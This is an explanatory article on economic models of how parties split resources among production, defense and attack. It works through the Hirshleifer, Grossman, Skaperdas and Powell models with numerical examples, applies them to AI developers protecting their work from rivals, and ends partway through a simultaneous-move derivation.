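# Allocating resources among production, defense and attack in conflict models, with application to AI developers and states

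## The choice between producing, guarding and taking

Economists use conflict models to study how people, firms and states divide limited resources when nobody guarantees that they will keep what they make. Most of economics assumes secure property, so producers decide only what to make and how. In a conflict model, they also decide how much of their resources to use for guarding their output and how much for trying to take someone else's.

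Suppose an AI company has 100 units of staff time and computing power for the coming year. A rival may steal or disrupt its work, and no court can stop this, perhaps because the rival is a foreign state. The 100 units are the developer's endowment, the fixed stock it must divide among production, defense and attack. Production is effort that creates value, which for an AI developer means capability progress. Defense is effort that only protects what its owner has produced, such as engineers' work to harden the network. Attack is effort to seize, copy or destroy what the rival has produced.

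Production, defense and attack compete for the same people and machines. An engineer who spends a week on access controls can't spend that week training a model. If a developer with 100 units of resources puts 20 into defense and 10 into attack, 70 remain for production. Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, compares the choice to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the opponent. A runner who practices tripping has less time to practice running.

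Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, uses "anarchy" to mean a situation in which no outside laws, courts or police enforce contracts, so an agreement holds only as far as the parties can enforce it themselves. Relations between states come closest to this. A company inside a working legal system is further from it, though perhaps not as far as it seems. Herschel Grossman, in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001), remarks that even in an advanced modern state, the most important thing people do to secure their property is probably to lock their doors.

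### From effort to shares

A model needs some rule that connects what each side spends with what each side ends up holding. Economists call the rule a contest success function: a formula that turns the parties' conflict efforts into winning probabilities or shares. The most common version, the ratio form, comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which is spending to win favors such as a monopoly or a subsidy. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes it for two sides with efforts C₁ and C₂ as

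p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

where p₁ is the first side's share. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a given advantage in effort raises the share won. (Hirshleifer first called it the "mass effect parameter"; the newer name appears in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995).)

Suppose one side spends 30 units and the other 10. With m = 1, the bigger spender gets 30/40, or 75%. With m = 2, the formula squares the spending, and the bigger spender gets 900/1,000, or 90%. With m = 0.5, the formula uses square roots, about 5.5 and 3.2, and the bigger spender gets only 63%.

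The exponent m partly reflects how much luck affects the outcome. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a derivation in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and a higher m means less randomness in who comes out ahead. In Skaperdas's historical example, the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe. The exponent also determines how the returns to effort change. At m = 1 or below, each added unit of effort brings a smaller gain than the last. At m = 3, against an opponent who spends 100 units, the gain from each added unit rises until a side reaches about 79 units and falls after that. Most modelers keep m at or below 1, because above that level the model may have no stable solution in which each side picks one definite amount.

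The result p₁ can be either a side's probability of winning everything or the share it keeps for certain. The two interpretations are equivalent for a party that cares only about its average outcome, but a party that fears ruin would prefer the certain share. An AI developer could face either case. A thief who gets a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and are enough to run it) has the whole model, while a slow leak of research ideas is closer to losing a share.

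The ratio form as written treats a unit on one side as equal to a unit on the other. Guards and thieves are rarely so evenly matched, and Grossman therefore adds a second parameter, θ, the relative effectiveness of attack: how many units of defense one unit of attack offsets. If the owner spends D on defense and the rival spends A on attack, the share that stays secure is

D / (D + θA)

With 20 units of defense against 10 of attack, the owner keeps 20/30, or 67%, when θ = 1. When θ = 1/4, each unit of attack offsets only a quarter-unit of defense, and the owner keeps 20/22.5, or 89%. When θ = 2, the owner keeps half. Grossman restricts θ to values below 1, because otherwise an owner could do better by handing its property to the rival and then attacking to get it back. He takes θ to reflect law and custom as well as the technology of breaking in and keeping out, so a legal system that makes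 stolen goods harder to use would lower θ.

*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) combines both features in one formula, with an exponent for decisiveness and a weight for the side with the built-in advantage. A weight of 0.8 for the defender corresponds to θ = 1/4. With that weight and m = 2, the 20 units of defense against 10 of attack now secure 94%.

The developer faces this trade-off even if the rival's attack stays at 10 units and the developer makes no attacks of its own. The amounts below are output kept, which is production multiplied by the secure share.

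| Defense | Production | Output kept, θ = 1 | Output kept, θ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| 30 | 70 | 52.5 | 64.6 |
| 40 | 60 | 48.0 | 56.5 |

More defense always raises the secure share of output, but it also reduces output. Beyond about 23 units of defense when θ = 1, or about 13 or 14 when θ = 1/4, the developer keeps less in total.

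The top row is doubtful because it assumes that a developer with no defense loses everything to any attack, however weak. Hirshleifer regarded this as a serious weakness of the ratio form, since a victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists. He proposed an alternative in which the share depends on the difference between the two efforts, so that a side that spends nothing still keeps something. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 units and takes 93%, while the other spends nothing and keeps 7%. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. A break-in at a large company seems closer to the second kind of conflict. Most of the literature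 still uses the ratio form, in large part because it is easier to solve.

No one derived these formulas by measuring conflicts, either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of them, although economists routinely estimate the corresponding formulas for production. Any number a conflict model produces therefore depends on values of m and θ that the modeler chose.

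### Equilibrium and the order of moves

The table fixes the rival's attack at 10 units, but the rival chooses that number based on what the developer has and how well the developer guards it. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, though the equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

In a simple case, θ is 1/4 and the rival has 100 units of its own, which nobody attacks, so each unit it spends on attack reduces its own output by one unit. If both sides choose at the same time, in equilibrium the developer spends about 14.6 units on defense and the rival spends about 12.1 on attack. The developer produces 85.4 and keeps 83% of it, or 70.7, which is about 29 less than the 100 it could have had with no threat of attack. The rival takes 14.6, for a net gain of 2.5 after subtracting the 12.1 it spent. Neither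 side could do better by changing only its own spending.

Now suppose the developer moves first, choosing a defense that the rival can see and that the developer cannot later undo. If it chooses 20 units, the rival's first unit of attack would bring in exactly one unit of loot, only replacing the unit used, and every further unit would bring in less, so the rival does not attack. The developer keeps all 80 units of its output, compared with 70.7 before, even though it puts more into defense. The deterrence level is the smallest defense at which a rival who sees it prefers not to attack, which here is 20 units.

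The developer cannot get this result when both choose at once. If it expected no attack, it would want to cut its defense to almost nothing, and the rival, expecting that, would attack. Moving first helps only because the rival can see the defense and the developer cannot reverse it. Grossman explicitly requires that the defense be irreversible and that θ be low enough. In the example, a θ of 1 would raise the deterrence level to 50 units, half the endowment. Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares* (1995) builds a full model around the distinction between offensive weapons and fortifications. In one possible equilibrium of that model, nobody acquires offensive weapons.

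A visible defense that is too weak to deter an attack can draw a heavier one. Zhuang and Bier (2007), who modeled protection against terrorism and natural disasters, found that an attacker who sees more defense may reduce its effort because attacking has become less profitable, or increase it to make up for the lower chance of success. Both effects appear in the stripped-down case. A rival attacks with about 16 units when it sees 1 unit of defense, about 24 when it sees 5, 20 when it sees 10, and none when it sees 20. On these numbers, a developer that moves from token to modest security would draw a heavier attack but still keep more of its output.

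### A prize that shrinks

Most economic models of contests assume a prize of fixed size. For example, two firms might lobby for a license that is worth 200 however much they spend. With m = 1, each spends 50 in equilibrium and has an even chance of winning, so its expected net gain is 50. If one firm spent 40 instead, its expected net gain would fall to 48.9, and if it spent 60, to 49.1, so neither firm benefits from changing its spending. *Production Conflict Models* notes that total spending in such contests can even exceed the value of the prize.

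In the models relevant here, the parties produce the prize themselves, from the same endowment they use to fight. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, defines a contest broadly enough to include a prize whose size depends on what the contenders do. Garfinkel and Skaperdas present this kind of model alongside one in which the prize is fixed. In their production model, each party splits its endowment between production and arms, and the contest determines who gets the combined output. Arms are a single kind of effort, used both to take and to protect.

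If two parties have 100 units each and each puts 20 into arms, they produce 160 between them and, with m = 1, get 80 each. If one of them raises its arms to 30, total output drops to 150, but its share rises to 60%, so it gets 90 while the other gets 60. It gains even though output falls because the lost output comes out of a common pool. A party that arms at the expense of production loses only the share of that output it would have won, and its rival loses the rest, whereas the lobbying firm pays the whole cost of its own lobbying.

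Arms spending has a limit, however. Neither side can spend more than its endowment, and if both put all 100 units into arms, nothing is left to win. The models are meant to determine how far short of that point the parties stop, and whether the richer or the poorer side comes out ahead.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that people can gain by taking as well as by producing is older than the formal models of conflict. Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 that self-interested people act either with the consent of those they affect, which he called contract, or without it, which he called war. Vilfredo Pareto, in his *Manual of Political Economy* of 1906, divided human effort between producing goods and appropriating goods that others have produced. Economists later developed the theory of contract and production at length but gave relatively little attention to war and appropriation.

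The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, best known for his statistical work, was the first to model the choice, in a few pages of *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* (1954). He was trying to explain why some regions are rich and others poor. According to *Main research areas*, a University of Oslo page on his work, he wanted a model in which countries behave in roughly the same way and still end up far apart economically. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that these pages had no discernible influence. In 1974 Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer described an equilibrium among people who steal from one another but spend nothing specifically on protection. In 1982 Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart published what Hirshleifer believed was the first model to include both offense and defense.

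Continuous research on the subject began only in the late 1980s. Hirshleifer published a full model of production and fighting in 1988 and a comparison of contest success functions in 1989. Grossman and Skaperdas published their own models soon after.

Most of what economists know about the choice is still theory about what parties would do, given an endowment, a formula and an order of moves. Experimenters have since tested some of the predictions on volunteers who play for money, and budgets record what states and firms spend on arms and protection. The material on AI developers is more limited and consists of security plans, reported breaches, a few formal models and a good deal of argument.

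## Models in which the same arms take and protect

Economists call the choice between arms and production "guns versus butter" when the same arms can both take and protect, as soldiers and warships can. The production model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas is the standard version, and much of the later work studies the effect of changing one of its assumptions.

Two parties with endowments R₁ and R₂ choose arms g₁ and g₂ at the same time and turn the rest into output, one unit for one unit. The ratio form divides the pool, so the first party ends up with

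V₁ = [g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)] × (R₁ + R₂ − g₁ − g₂)

These models also apply when output is not physically pooled, because a party that keeps 60% of its own output and seizes 60% of the other's ends up with 60% of the total.

### How much each side arms

One more unit of arms raises a party's share and shrinks the pool by one unit. The party should keep adding arms until the two effects cancel. Write Y for the pool and p₁ and p₂ for the shares. By calculus, the last unit of arms raises the first party's share by m p₁p₂/g₁, which is worth that amount times Y. The same unit removes one unit of output, of which the party would have received p₁. Setting gain equal to loss gives

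m p₁p₂Y / g₁ = p₁, so g₁ = m p₂Y

and, for the other party, g₂ = m p₁Y. Dividing one by the other leaves g₁/g₂ = p₂/p₁. If the first party had more arms, the left side would be above 1, but its share would be larger too, which would put the right side below 1. Only equal arms satisfy the equation. Each share is then one half, and substituting that back in gives

g = [m / (1 + m)] × (R₁ + R₂)/2

With equal endowments R, each party puts mR/(1+m) into arms and ends with R/(1+m). At m = 1, each puts half its endowment into arms. If each starts with 100 units, each arms with 50, produces 50 and ends with 50, instead of the 100 each would have if property were secure. Neither can do better by changing its arms alone, since a party that moved to 51 or 49 units would end with 49.99. The parties could not hold to a lower level, such as 20 units of arms each, without enforcement, because either would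 gain by adding more.

When decisiveness is lower, each side arms much less. At m = 1/2 each puts 33 into arms and keeps 67, and at m = 1/4 each puts in 20 and keeps 80. Even 20 percent is far above the few percent of national income that most states spend on their armed forces. This is one sign that the benchmark, in which all output can be seized, overstates how insecure most property is.

At m = 1 the arithmetic is the same as in the lobbying contest over a license worth 200. The first party's income is its share of (200 − g₁ − g₂), which is g₁ less than its share of 200. At lower values of m the producers spend more than the lobbying firms, because part of what each producer spends on arms comes out of its rival's income. With m = 1/2, the producers would spend 33 each and the lobbying firms 25.

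### The paradox of power

The two endowments enter the formula for arms only through their average. If one party has 140 units and the other 60, with m = 1, the average is still 100, so each party puts 50 into arms. The richer party then produces 90 and the poorer party 10. Each receives 50 from the pool of 100, so the richer party loses its initial advantage of more than two to one.

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) attributed this to the poorer side fighting harder, because it has more to gain from fighting than from producing. In the example, the poorer side puts 83% of its endowment into arms and the richer side puts in 36%. The richer side could easily arm more, but 90 of the 100 units in the pool are its own output. If it raised its arms to 70, its share would rise to 58%, but the pool would shrink to 80, and it would end with 46.7 instead of 50. Hirshleifer used the same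 reasoning to explain political redistribution from rich to poor. In a later chapter, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith studied the question in laboratory experiments.

He distinguished a strong form of the paradox, in which the two sides end up equal, from a weak form, in which the gap only narrows. He also found an exception: when conflict is decisive enough, the richer side gains ground. The table shows all three outcomes for endowments of 140 and 60. (In this model an equilibrium exists even when m is above 1.)

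| m | Arms, richer / poorer | Output | Income, richer / poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 100 | 50 / 50 |
| 2 | 66.3 / 60 | 73.7 | 40.5 / 33.2 |
| 4 | 75.1 / 60 | 64.9 | 46.1 / 18.8 |

With secure property the poorer party would have 60. At m = 1 it narrows the gap with its rival but ends up with less than 60, so both sides would be better off if someone enforced property rights. At m = 0.5 it ends up with 66.7 and has a selfish reason to prefer anarchy. The richer party loses more than half its income in every row. Its lead, measured as a ratio of incomes, grows beyond what it would be with secure property only when m is close to 4, well outside the range that most modelers use.

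When m is above 1.5, the formula gives a level of arms greater than the poorer party's 60 units, so that party puts all 60 into arms, produces nothing, and has only what it takes as income. The same happens at m = 1 if the poorer party has less than a third of the richer party's endowment. With endowments of 180 and 20, the poorer party puts all 20 units into arms and the richer party puts in about 43. The richer party's income is then 93.5 and the poorer party's is 43.2. The ratio between them has fallen from nine to one to about two to one, and the poorer party has more than doubled what it started with.

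Incomes are therefore equal only if the poorer side is not too poor. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, analyzes the corresponding case, in which two nations fight over an outside prize. When both are too poor to reach the equilibrium effort, each spends everything and their rewards are proportional to their wealth, so there is no paradox. According to the notes, the formula comes close to assuming the equal outcome because it makes fighting skill independent of wealth.

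The other requirement is additive output, meaning that every unit a party puts into production yields the same amount and the two parties' products are interchangeable. With diminishing returns, a rich party gives up little by moving its last units into arms, so it will arm more heavily than a poor one. Skaperdas reports that a larger endowment brings more power when the two sides' outputs complement each other or the parties dislike risk. Whether a poorer rival can fight a leading AI developer to equality would therefore depend partly on how quickly the developer's returns to extra staff and computing power diminish.

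Differences in productivity have a stronger effect than differences in wealth. Suppose that both parties have 100 units, m = 1, and the first can turn each unit into two units of output. The first party now gives up twice as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it puts in 44 while the other puts in 62. Output is 150, and the productive party gets 62 of it and the unproductive one 88. If they had been equally productive, each would have had 50, so the first party's improvement gives it 12 more units and its rival 38 more. Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez on cases where the effect is bad enough that a country would turn down a better technology offered free. He also points to the tribal federations of Central Asia, which repeatedly conquered richer settled states, and to Ibn Khaldun's theory that conquerors from the steppe grow civilized and soft until new ones conquer them. He warns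 against taking the result literally, though, because it does not always hold with other production functions and some productive states in history were powerful.

### When anarchy lasts

In all these examples, a party can lose its output but not its endowment. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer instead had the parties fight over the resources themselves. His cases included gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals. He considered anarchy a kind of order because two sides may hold stable territories for a long time with nobody in charge.

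The danger is that winning pays for more winning. Suppose each side devotes a fraction f of whatever it holds to fighting. Its fighting effort then depends on its holdings, which depend on its fighting effort. Solving the ratio form for the holdings gives

R₁/R₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1−m))

At m = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and a side that devotes a 10% larger share of its resources to fighting than its rival does holds 10% more territory. At m = 0.9 the exponent is 9, and the same difference gives it 2.4 times as much territory as its rival. As m approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and any small advantage builds on itself until one side has everything. In equilibrium each side devotes a share m/(2−m) of its resources to fighting, which rises from a third at m = 0.5 to 82% at m = 0.9.

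Hirshleifer's first condition for anarchy to last is therefore low decisiveness, meaning strongly diminishing returns to fighting. His second is that incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Suppose two sides split 200 units equally and each needs an income of 40. At m = 0.5, each spends 33 of its 100 units on fighting and has an income of 67. At m = 0.8, each would have an income of only 33, too little to survive, even though the division of territory would be stable. When either condition fails, anarchy gives way to hierarchy, with someone in control, or to what Hirshleifer called amorphy, a formless state without settled holdings.

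When m = 1, both sides in the first model waste half their resources but carry on indefinitely, while in the second model the balance between them collapses. The difference comes from what a loser has left to fight with the next time. A state that loses a year's harvest can rearm, but one that loses its farmland may not be able to. For an AI developer, the corresponding question is whether an attack takes some of its output or cuts into the staff, computing power and revenue it needs for the following year.

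### When neither side arms

The ratio form rules out disarmament because even the smallest effort takes everything from an unarmed opponent. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas 1992) uses a more general contest function, in which the first unit of arms may have only a modest effect. In this model, two self-interested parties who meet only once may both choose to have no arms.

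As before, the choice depends on what a party gains and loses from one more unit of arms, in this case the first. Two equally productive parties with 100 units each and no arms each get half of a pool of 200. If one party turns a unit into arms, the pool shrinks by one unit and that party loses half a unit of output. If the arms raise its share by a quarter of a percentage point, it also gains half a unit, so it has no reason to arm. Neither side arms if the effect is this size or smaller. The result is sensitive to the size of the effect, and with Hirshleifer's difference form, doubling it takes both parties from no arms to 50 units each.

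Unarmed peace is easier when the parties are similar in productivity, because a much less productive party gives up little by arming. Skaperdas also found that one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate. If the difference form is used again, with the first unit of arms worth a quarter of a percentage point but the first party twice as productive, the less productive party arms about 44 units. The more productive party arms none, because it would lose too much output by arming. It gives up half of the 200 units it makes and ends with 100, while the less productive party ends with 156. The arrangement is peaceful in the sense that there is no fighting, although one party is armed.

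### Settling under threat

The benchmark doesn't specify whether the parties fight or divide the pool into the shares a fight would give them on average. Garfinkel and Skaperdas distinguish the two by adding a negotiation stage. The parties choose their arms, then negotiate, and fight only if the talks fail. Since war destroys things, both can gain by settling. A cautious party has a further reason to settle, because a war might leave it with nothing. So does a party that couldn't make good use of everything it might win, such as a country that would conquer more land than its people can farm.

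A settlement saves what war would have destroyed, but it may not reduce arming. Suppose war would destroy 20% of output, with m = 1 and endowments that average 100. Parties who expect war put 50 each into arms and end with 40 each. If they instead expect to divide the pool in proportion to their chances of winning, they still put 50 each into arms, because each unit of arms raises their share of the pool by as much as it would have raised their chance of winning a war. They then end with 50 each.

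Arms fall if the parties bargain differently. Suppose each first gets what it could expect from war, and they then split equally the 20% of the pool that war would have destroyed. A party's arms now affect the division of only 80% of the pool. Each side puts 44 into arms and ends with 56. If war would destroy half the pool, arms fall to 33 and incomes rise to 67. These parties are therefore better off when war would be more destructive, provided they never fight it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude more generally from related work that the less a division depends on what each side could win by force, the less both will arm. They suggest that norms against making threats could help, even where no authority can enforce them.

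Wars are usually explained by misjudgment and private information, since each side has reason to exaggerate its strength. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that war can also break out between parties who know everything about each other. Their model has two periods, with a prize of fixed size in each. The parties can agree on how to divide the current prize, but they cannot commit to future arms levels. If they settle, both must arm again in the second period, whereas a war removes the loser, so the winner never has to arm again. With evenly matched parties, m = 1, and a future that counts as much as the present, both prefer war whenever it would destroy less than 20% of the prize. If the future counts half as much, the threshold is about 14%, and if it does not count at all, they never prefer war.

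Patience can make a threat of retaliation more effective, but it also raises the value of getting rid of a rival for good. The second effect runs against the common intuition that parties who deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate when they have a long future ahead of them.

### Arms that keep the peace

A two-period model may be too short to judge by, because states have no future to protect in the last period. *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that interact over infinitely many rounds. In each round, each state divides its resources between arms and the things it values for their own sake, then decides whether to attack. Powell derived sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which neither state ever attacks. One of the peaceful equilibria gives both states more than any other. In that equilibrium, each state's choice depends only on the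 current situation, so peace doesn't rely on punishing past behavior.

In such a peace, each state must keep enough arms that the other does better by leaving it alone. Since the same arms can also attack, each state's deterrent adds to the threat that the other must deter, and both pay for their arms in every round. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that Powell, like Skaperdas and Syropoulos in a different setting, found that putting more weight on the future can strengthen the incentive to arm. *Fighting Against the Odds* (Mehlum and Moene 2006) reaches a related conclusion about struggles for political power. When holding power gives the incumbent an advantage in the next fight, for example through control of the army and police, winning is worth more than the immediate spoils, and several conclusions from one-round models reverse.

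Most armed rivals spend most of the time paying for forces they don't use, and Powell's result describes this better than the benchmark does. It also includes the expense of staying armed, which has to be counted when comparing peace with war. A peace that takes a third of each side's resources every year may be worse for both than it looks, and an attack that would end the expense becomes more tempting.

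### The worst place for the balance

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe build on this idea of a costly peace in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They argue that states do best when defense has a large advantage, worst somewhere in the middle, and somewhat better again when offense has a large advantage. The standard view in international relations is that states are worse off the more their situation favors the attacker.

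Their model, which extends one by the political scientist James Fearon, has two identical states. Arms are still a single kind of effort, but the chance of winning now depends on who strikes first as well as on how much each side has. If the states stay at peace, they split the disputed goods and pay for arms forever. If they fight, one state disappears, and the winner takes the disputed goods and the loser's territory, stops arming, and bears the costs of the war.

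Suppose each state has 100 units a year and spends 10 on arms. The disputed goods are worth 40 a year, and the rival's territory would be worth 50 to a conqueror. The war would cost the equivalent of 20 a year, and each year counts 90% as much as the one before. In the simplest version of the model, a state attacks a passive rival only if its chance of winning is above 65%. If both states have to spend 30 on arms, that threshold falls to 54%, because peace is worth less. But if the war would cost more than 74 a year, neither state attacks even when victory is certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may satisfy it.

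When defense has a large advantage, small forces are enough to deter attack, and welfare is high. As the advantage shrinks, each state needs more arms to make an attack unattractive, so welfare falls even without war. Past some point, no level of arms that states can afford will deter attack, and war follows. A further shift toward offense then reduces the cost of war, because striking first comes to matter more than having the larger army, and states buy fewer arms. Bressler and colleagues also treat a war as a series of operations, fewer of which end in stalemate when the attacker has the advantage.

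A large enough shift toward offense can therefore leave the two states better off on average than an expensive peace did. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where more than a century of fighting among warlords ended around 1600 once new organization and weapons made it possible to hold large territories, and to Qin Shi Huang's nine-year conquest of the rest of China. They chose these cases to fit the mechanism, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. The average also combines a winner who takes everything with a loser who gets nothing from then on, so a state that expected to lose would have little reason to welcome a higher average.

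Bressler and colleagues are cautious about this result. Governments have often overestimated the advantage of offense. Germany expected a quick victory when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, as did Iraq when it invaded Iran in 1980. A state that acts as if it were on the right-hand side of the U when it is in the middle gets a long, heavily armed war, which is the worst outcome in the model. Federation would also end the need to arm, and without a war, if rivals agreed to it.

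## Models that separate defense from attack

In the models above, the same arms are used for defense and attack, so a party can't protect itself without becoming more dangerous to its rival. By contrast, a locked door or an encrypted disk protects its owner but threatens nobody, so the owner can add protection without giving rivals a reason to arm.

Grossman and Kim based their 1995 model on this difference. The owner builds fortifications first, and the rival sees them before deciding how many weapons to buy, so the owner can take the rival's response into account when choosing its defense.

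### The deterrence level

The following version is much simpler than theirs but keeps the order of moves. A defender with endowment E spends D on defense, which leaves an output of E − D. An attacker sees D and then spends A on attack. The defender keeps the share D/(D + θA) of its output and the attacker takes the rest. The attacker's own output is safe, each unit of attack costs it one unit of that output, and it has as many units as it wants to use. Its gain from attacking is

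[θA / (D + θA)] × (E − D) − A

The first sliver of attack is the most profitable, because each further unit raises the stolen share by less. Starting from no attack at all, a small amount of attack takes output at a rate of θ(E − D)/D per unit spent. If that rate is 1 or less, the attacker does better by staying at home. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for D gives the deterrence level:

D* = θE / (1 + θ)

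A defender that spends this much keeps all its remaining output, which is E/(1 + θ).

Deterrence may cost more than it is worth, however. If the defender stops short of D*, the attacker adds effort until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of loot, which happens when (D + θA)² = θD(E − D). Substituting this into the defender's share leaves the defender with

√[D(E − D) / θ]

This amount rises with D until D reaches half the endowment, and then it falls. When θ is below 1, the deterrence level D* is less than E/2, so each added unit of defense up to D* increases the amount. When θ is above 1, D reaches E/2 before D*, so the defender should stop at E/2, accept some theft, and keep E/(2√θ). At θ = 1 the two answers are the same. The table gives the results for an endowment of 100.

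| θ | Deterrence level | Best defense | Attack | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |

At θ = 4 the defender could still prevent every attack by spending 80 units, but it would have only 20 left. If it spends 50, it loses half of the remaining 50 to the attacker and ends with 25. The security share in this model rises with θ until it reaches one half, then stays there however effective attack becomes.

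### Weak attackers and small attacks

The result changes if the attacker has limited resources. The deterrence level stays the same, because it depends on whether even a very small attack would benefit the attacker, not on how large the attack could become. But the defender loses less by tolerating the attack, because the attacker can do less harm. For θ at 1 or below, deterrence is worthwhile only if the attacker's resources exceed a quarter of the deterrence level, which is 5 units at θ = 0.25. Against an attacker with only 2 units, the defender does best with about 6.6 units of defense and keeps 86.8, compared with 80 under full deterrence.

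Complete deterrence also depends on setting m = 1. At lower values of m, the ratio form gives very small efforts a very high return, so no amount of defense makes a tiny attack unprofitable as long as there is something to take. With m = 1/2 and θ = 0.25, an attacker that sees 20 units of defense attacks with about 7 units and takes about 18 of the defender's 80. This probably overstates the threat from small attacks, because an attacker may have fixed costs. A burglar, for example, has to buy tools and study the building before taking anything. In the numerical example, a fixed cost of 12 units would be enough to deter the attack. Still, the exact deterrence levels in the table depend on the formula, so a defender who doesn't know m can't use them to choose a safe level of defense.

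### How the published models differ

Grossman and Kim's own models are more detailed than this simplified version. The 1995 model has two opposing parties, neither of which can give up production entirely and live by predation. Their later models allow this. Grossman and Kim also consider that predation may destroy part of the wealth at stake, which the simplified version leaves out.

In *Predation and Accumulation*, Grossman and Kim (1995) model two families, a potential predator and its prey, over many generations. Each generation divides its inherited wealth among consumption, productive capital, and either weapons or fortifications. While the predator family is much poorer, the prey family tolerates its attacks, for much the same reason as in the 2-unit example. But with each generation the predator family grows richer relative to the prey family, whose property becomes less secure and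 whose capital grows more slowly. Eventually a generation of the prey family is better off paying for deterrence.

From then on the prey's property is perfectly secure, yet its capital grows even more slowly than it did in the earlier generations that put up with theft. The most secure generations invest the least because they face a stronger enemy and their fortifications use up wealth that could have gone into capital. Someone comparing the generations could wrongly conclude that security itself harms investment, and the same mistake is possible in any comparison of security spending with growth, including among companies.

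*Inequality, Predation and Welfare* (Grossman and Kim 1996) replaces the single attacker with a population in which some people are more skilled than others. The more skilled people first decide, as a group, how much effort producers will put into guarding. Each person then produces, or preys on producers if that yields more. The producers' secure share has the same form as before, with the number of predators in place of A.

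The amount of guarding needed to deter the poor doesn't depend on how many of them there are. More predators take more from producers, which makes honest work less attractive, but they also have to divide the loot among more people, and the two effects cancel. The loss from tolerating predation, however, grows with the number of poor people. Suppose that a better-off person produces three times as much as a poor one, and that deterring people as productive as oneself would take a fifth of one's consumption. Deterring the poor then leaves a better-off person with 57% of what he or she produces, because people with bad alternatives are harder to deter. If half the population is poor, tolerating predation would leave the better-off with less than half of what they produce, so they choose deterrence. If only a fifth is poor, tolerating predation leaves them with 67%, so they tolerate it.

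A society that reduces the number of its poor can therefore go from no predation to some. Grossman and Kim even find that when average skills are high, everyone, including the predators, can consume the most in an unequal society that tolerates predation. They assume that the better-off can agree on guarding and make everyone contribute. Owners might leave the guarding to others if each decided alone.

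Carter and Anderton have tested a model of this kind in the laboratory. An obvious assumption to test in this way is that people prey on others whenever it pays. Grossman and Kim themselves relax it in another paper, where some people never steal, however profitable it is.

### Attackers with something to lose

The attacker in the simplified model risks only the effort it spends. A state that attacks its neighbor may also lose what it already has, which makes it easier to deter. In *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (Grossman 2004), two states dispute a territory that both value equally. If they fight over it, together they spend half its value on the war. They can instead divide it, fortify the new border and promise not to attack. Each keeps its promise only if it wouldn't gain by breaking it.

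Grossman assumes that attack has the advantage over fortifications, which corresponds to θ above 1. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and θ = 2. The states divide it evenly, and each spends 17.2 units on fortifications. A state that broke its promise would do best to attack with about 20.7 units. It would win 71% of the time and, after subtracting what it spent on the attack, could expect 50, the value of the half it already holds. The promise is therefore credible, and each state ends with 32.8, compared with 25 in a war.

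If the attacker had no land to lose, the fortifications would have to be worth 200 units, twice the value of the territory, to make every attack unprofitable. When both sides have land at stake, both do better under a fortified peace than in a war as long as θ is below about 2.9. The border needs no fortifications if a unit spent on a counterattack is at least 41% as effective as a unit spent on striking first.

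The territory in this model has a fixed value, so spending on defense doesn't shrink the prize as it does in models where the parties produce it. Grossman also leaves out the damage a war would do, and including it would make peace easier still. An AI developer could deter a rival company with less defense than it would need against a foreign intelligence service, because a company with customers and assets within reach of a court has more to lose by stealing.

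### When both sides choose at once

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, study the case in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The defender has endowment E_D and the attacker has E_A, and each divides its endowment between output and guns. Each gun uses c_D units of the defender's endowment or c_A units of the attacker's. Each side's probability of winning equals its share of all guns, which is x_A/(x_A + x_D) for an attacker with x_A guns facing a defender with x_D. If the attacker wins, it takes all the defender's output. The attacker keeps its own output whether it wins or loses.

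When the parties care only about average outcomes, this is the simplified model with simultaneous moves, and θ equals c_D/c_A. If a gun costs the defender twice as much as it costs the attacker, each unit of resources the attacker spends offsets two that the defender spends.

In equilibrium, the attacker's last gun must bring in exactly what it costs, and their equation (4) states this as

x_D(E_D − c_D x_D) / (x_A + x_D)² = c_A

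The corresponding condition for the defender reduces to

x_A = c_D x_D² / (E_D − 2c_D x_D)

Write s for √[c_A/(c_A + 4c_D)]. Solving the two conditions together gives

x_D = (E_D/2c_D)(1 − s) and x_A = (E_D/4c_D)(1 − s)²/s

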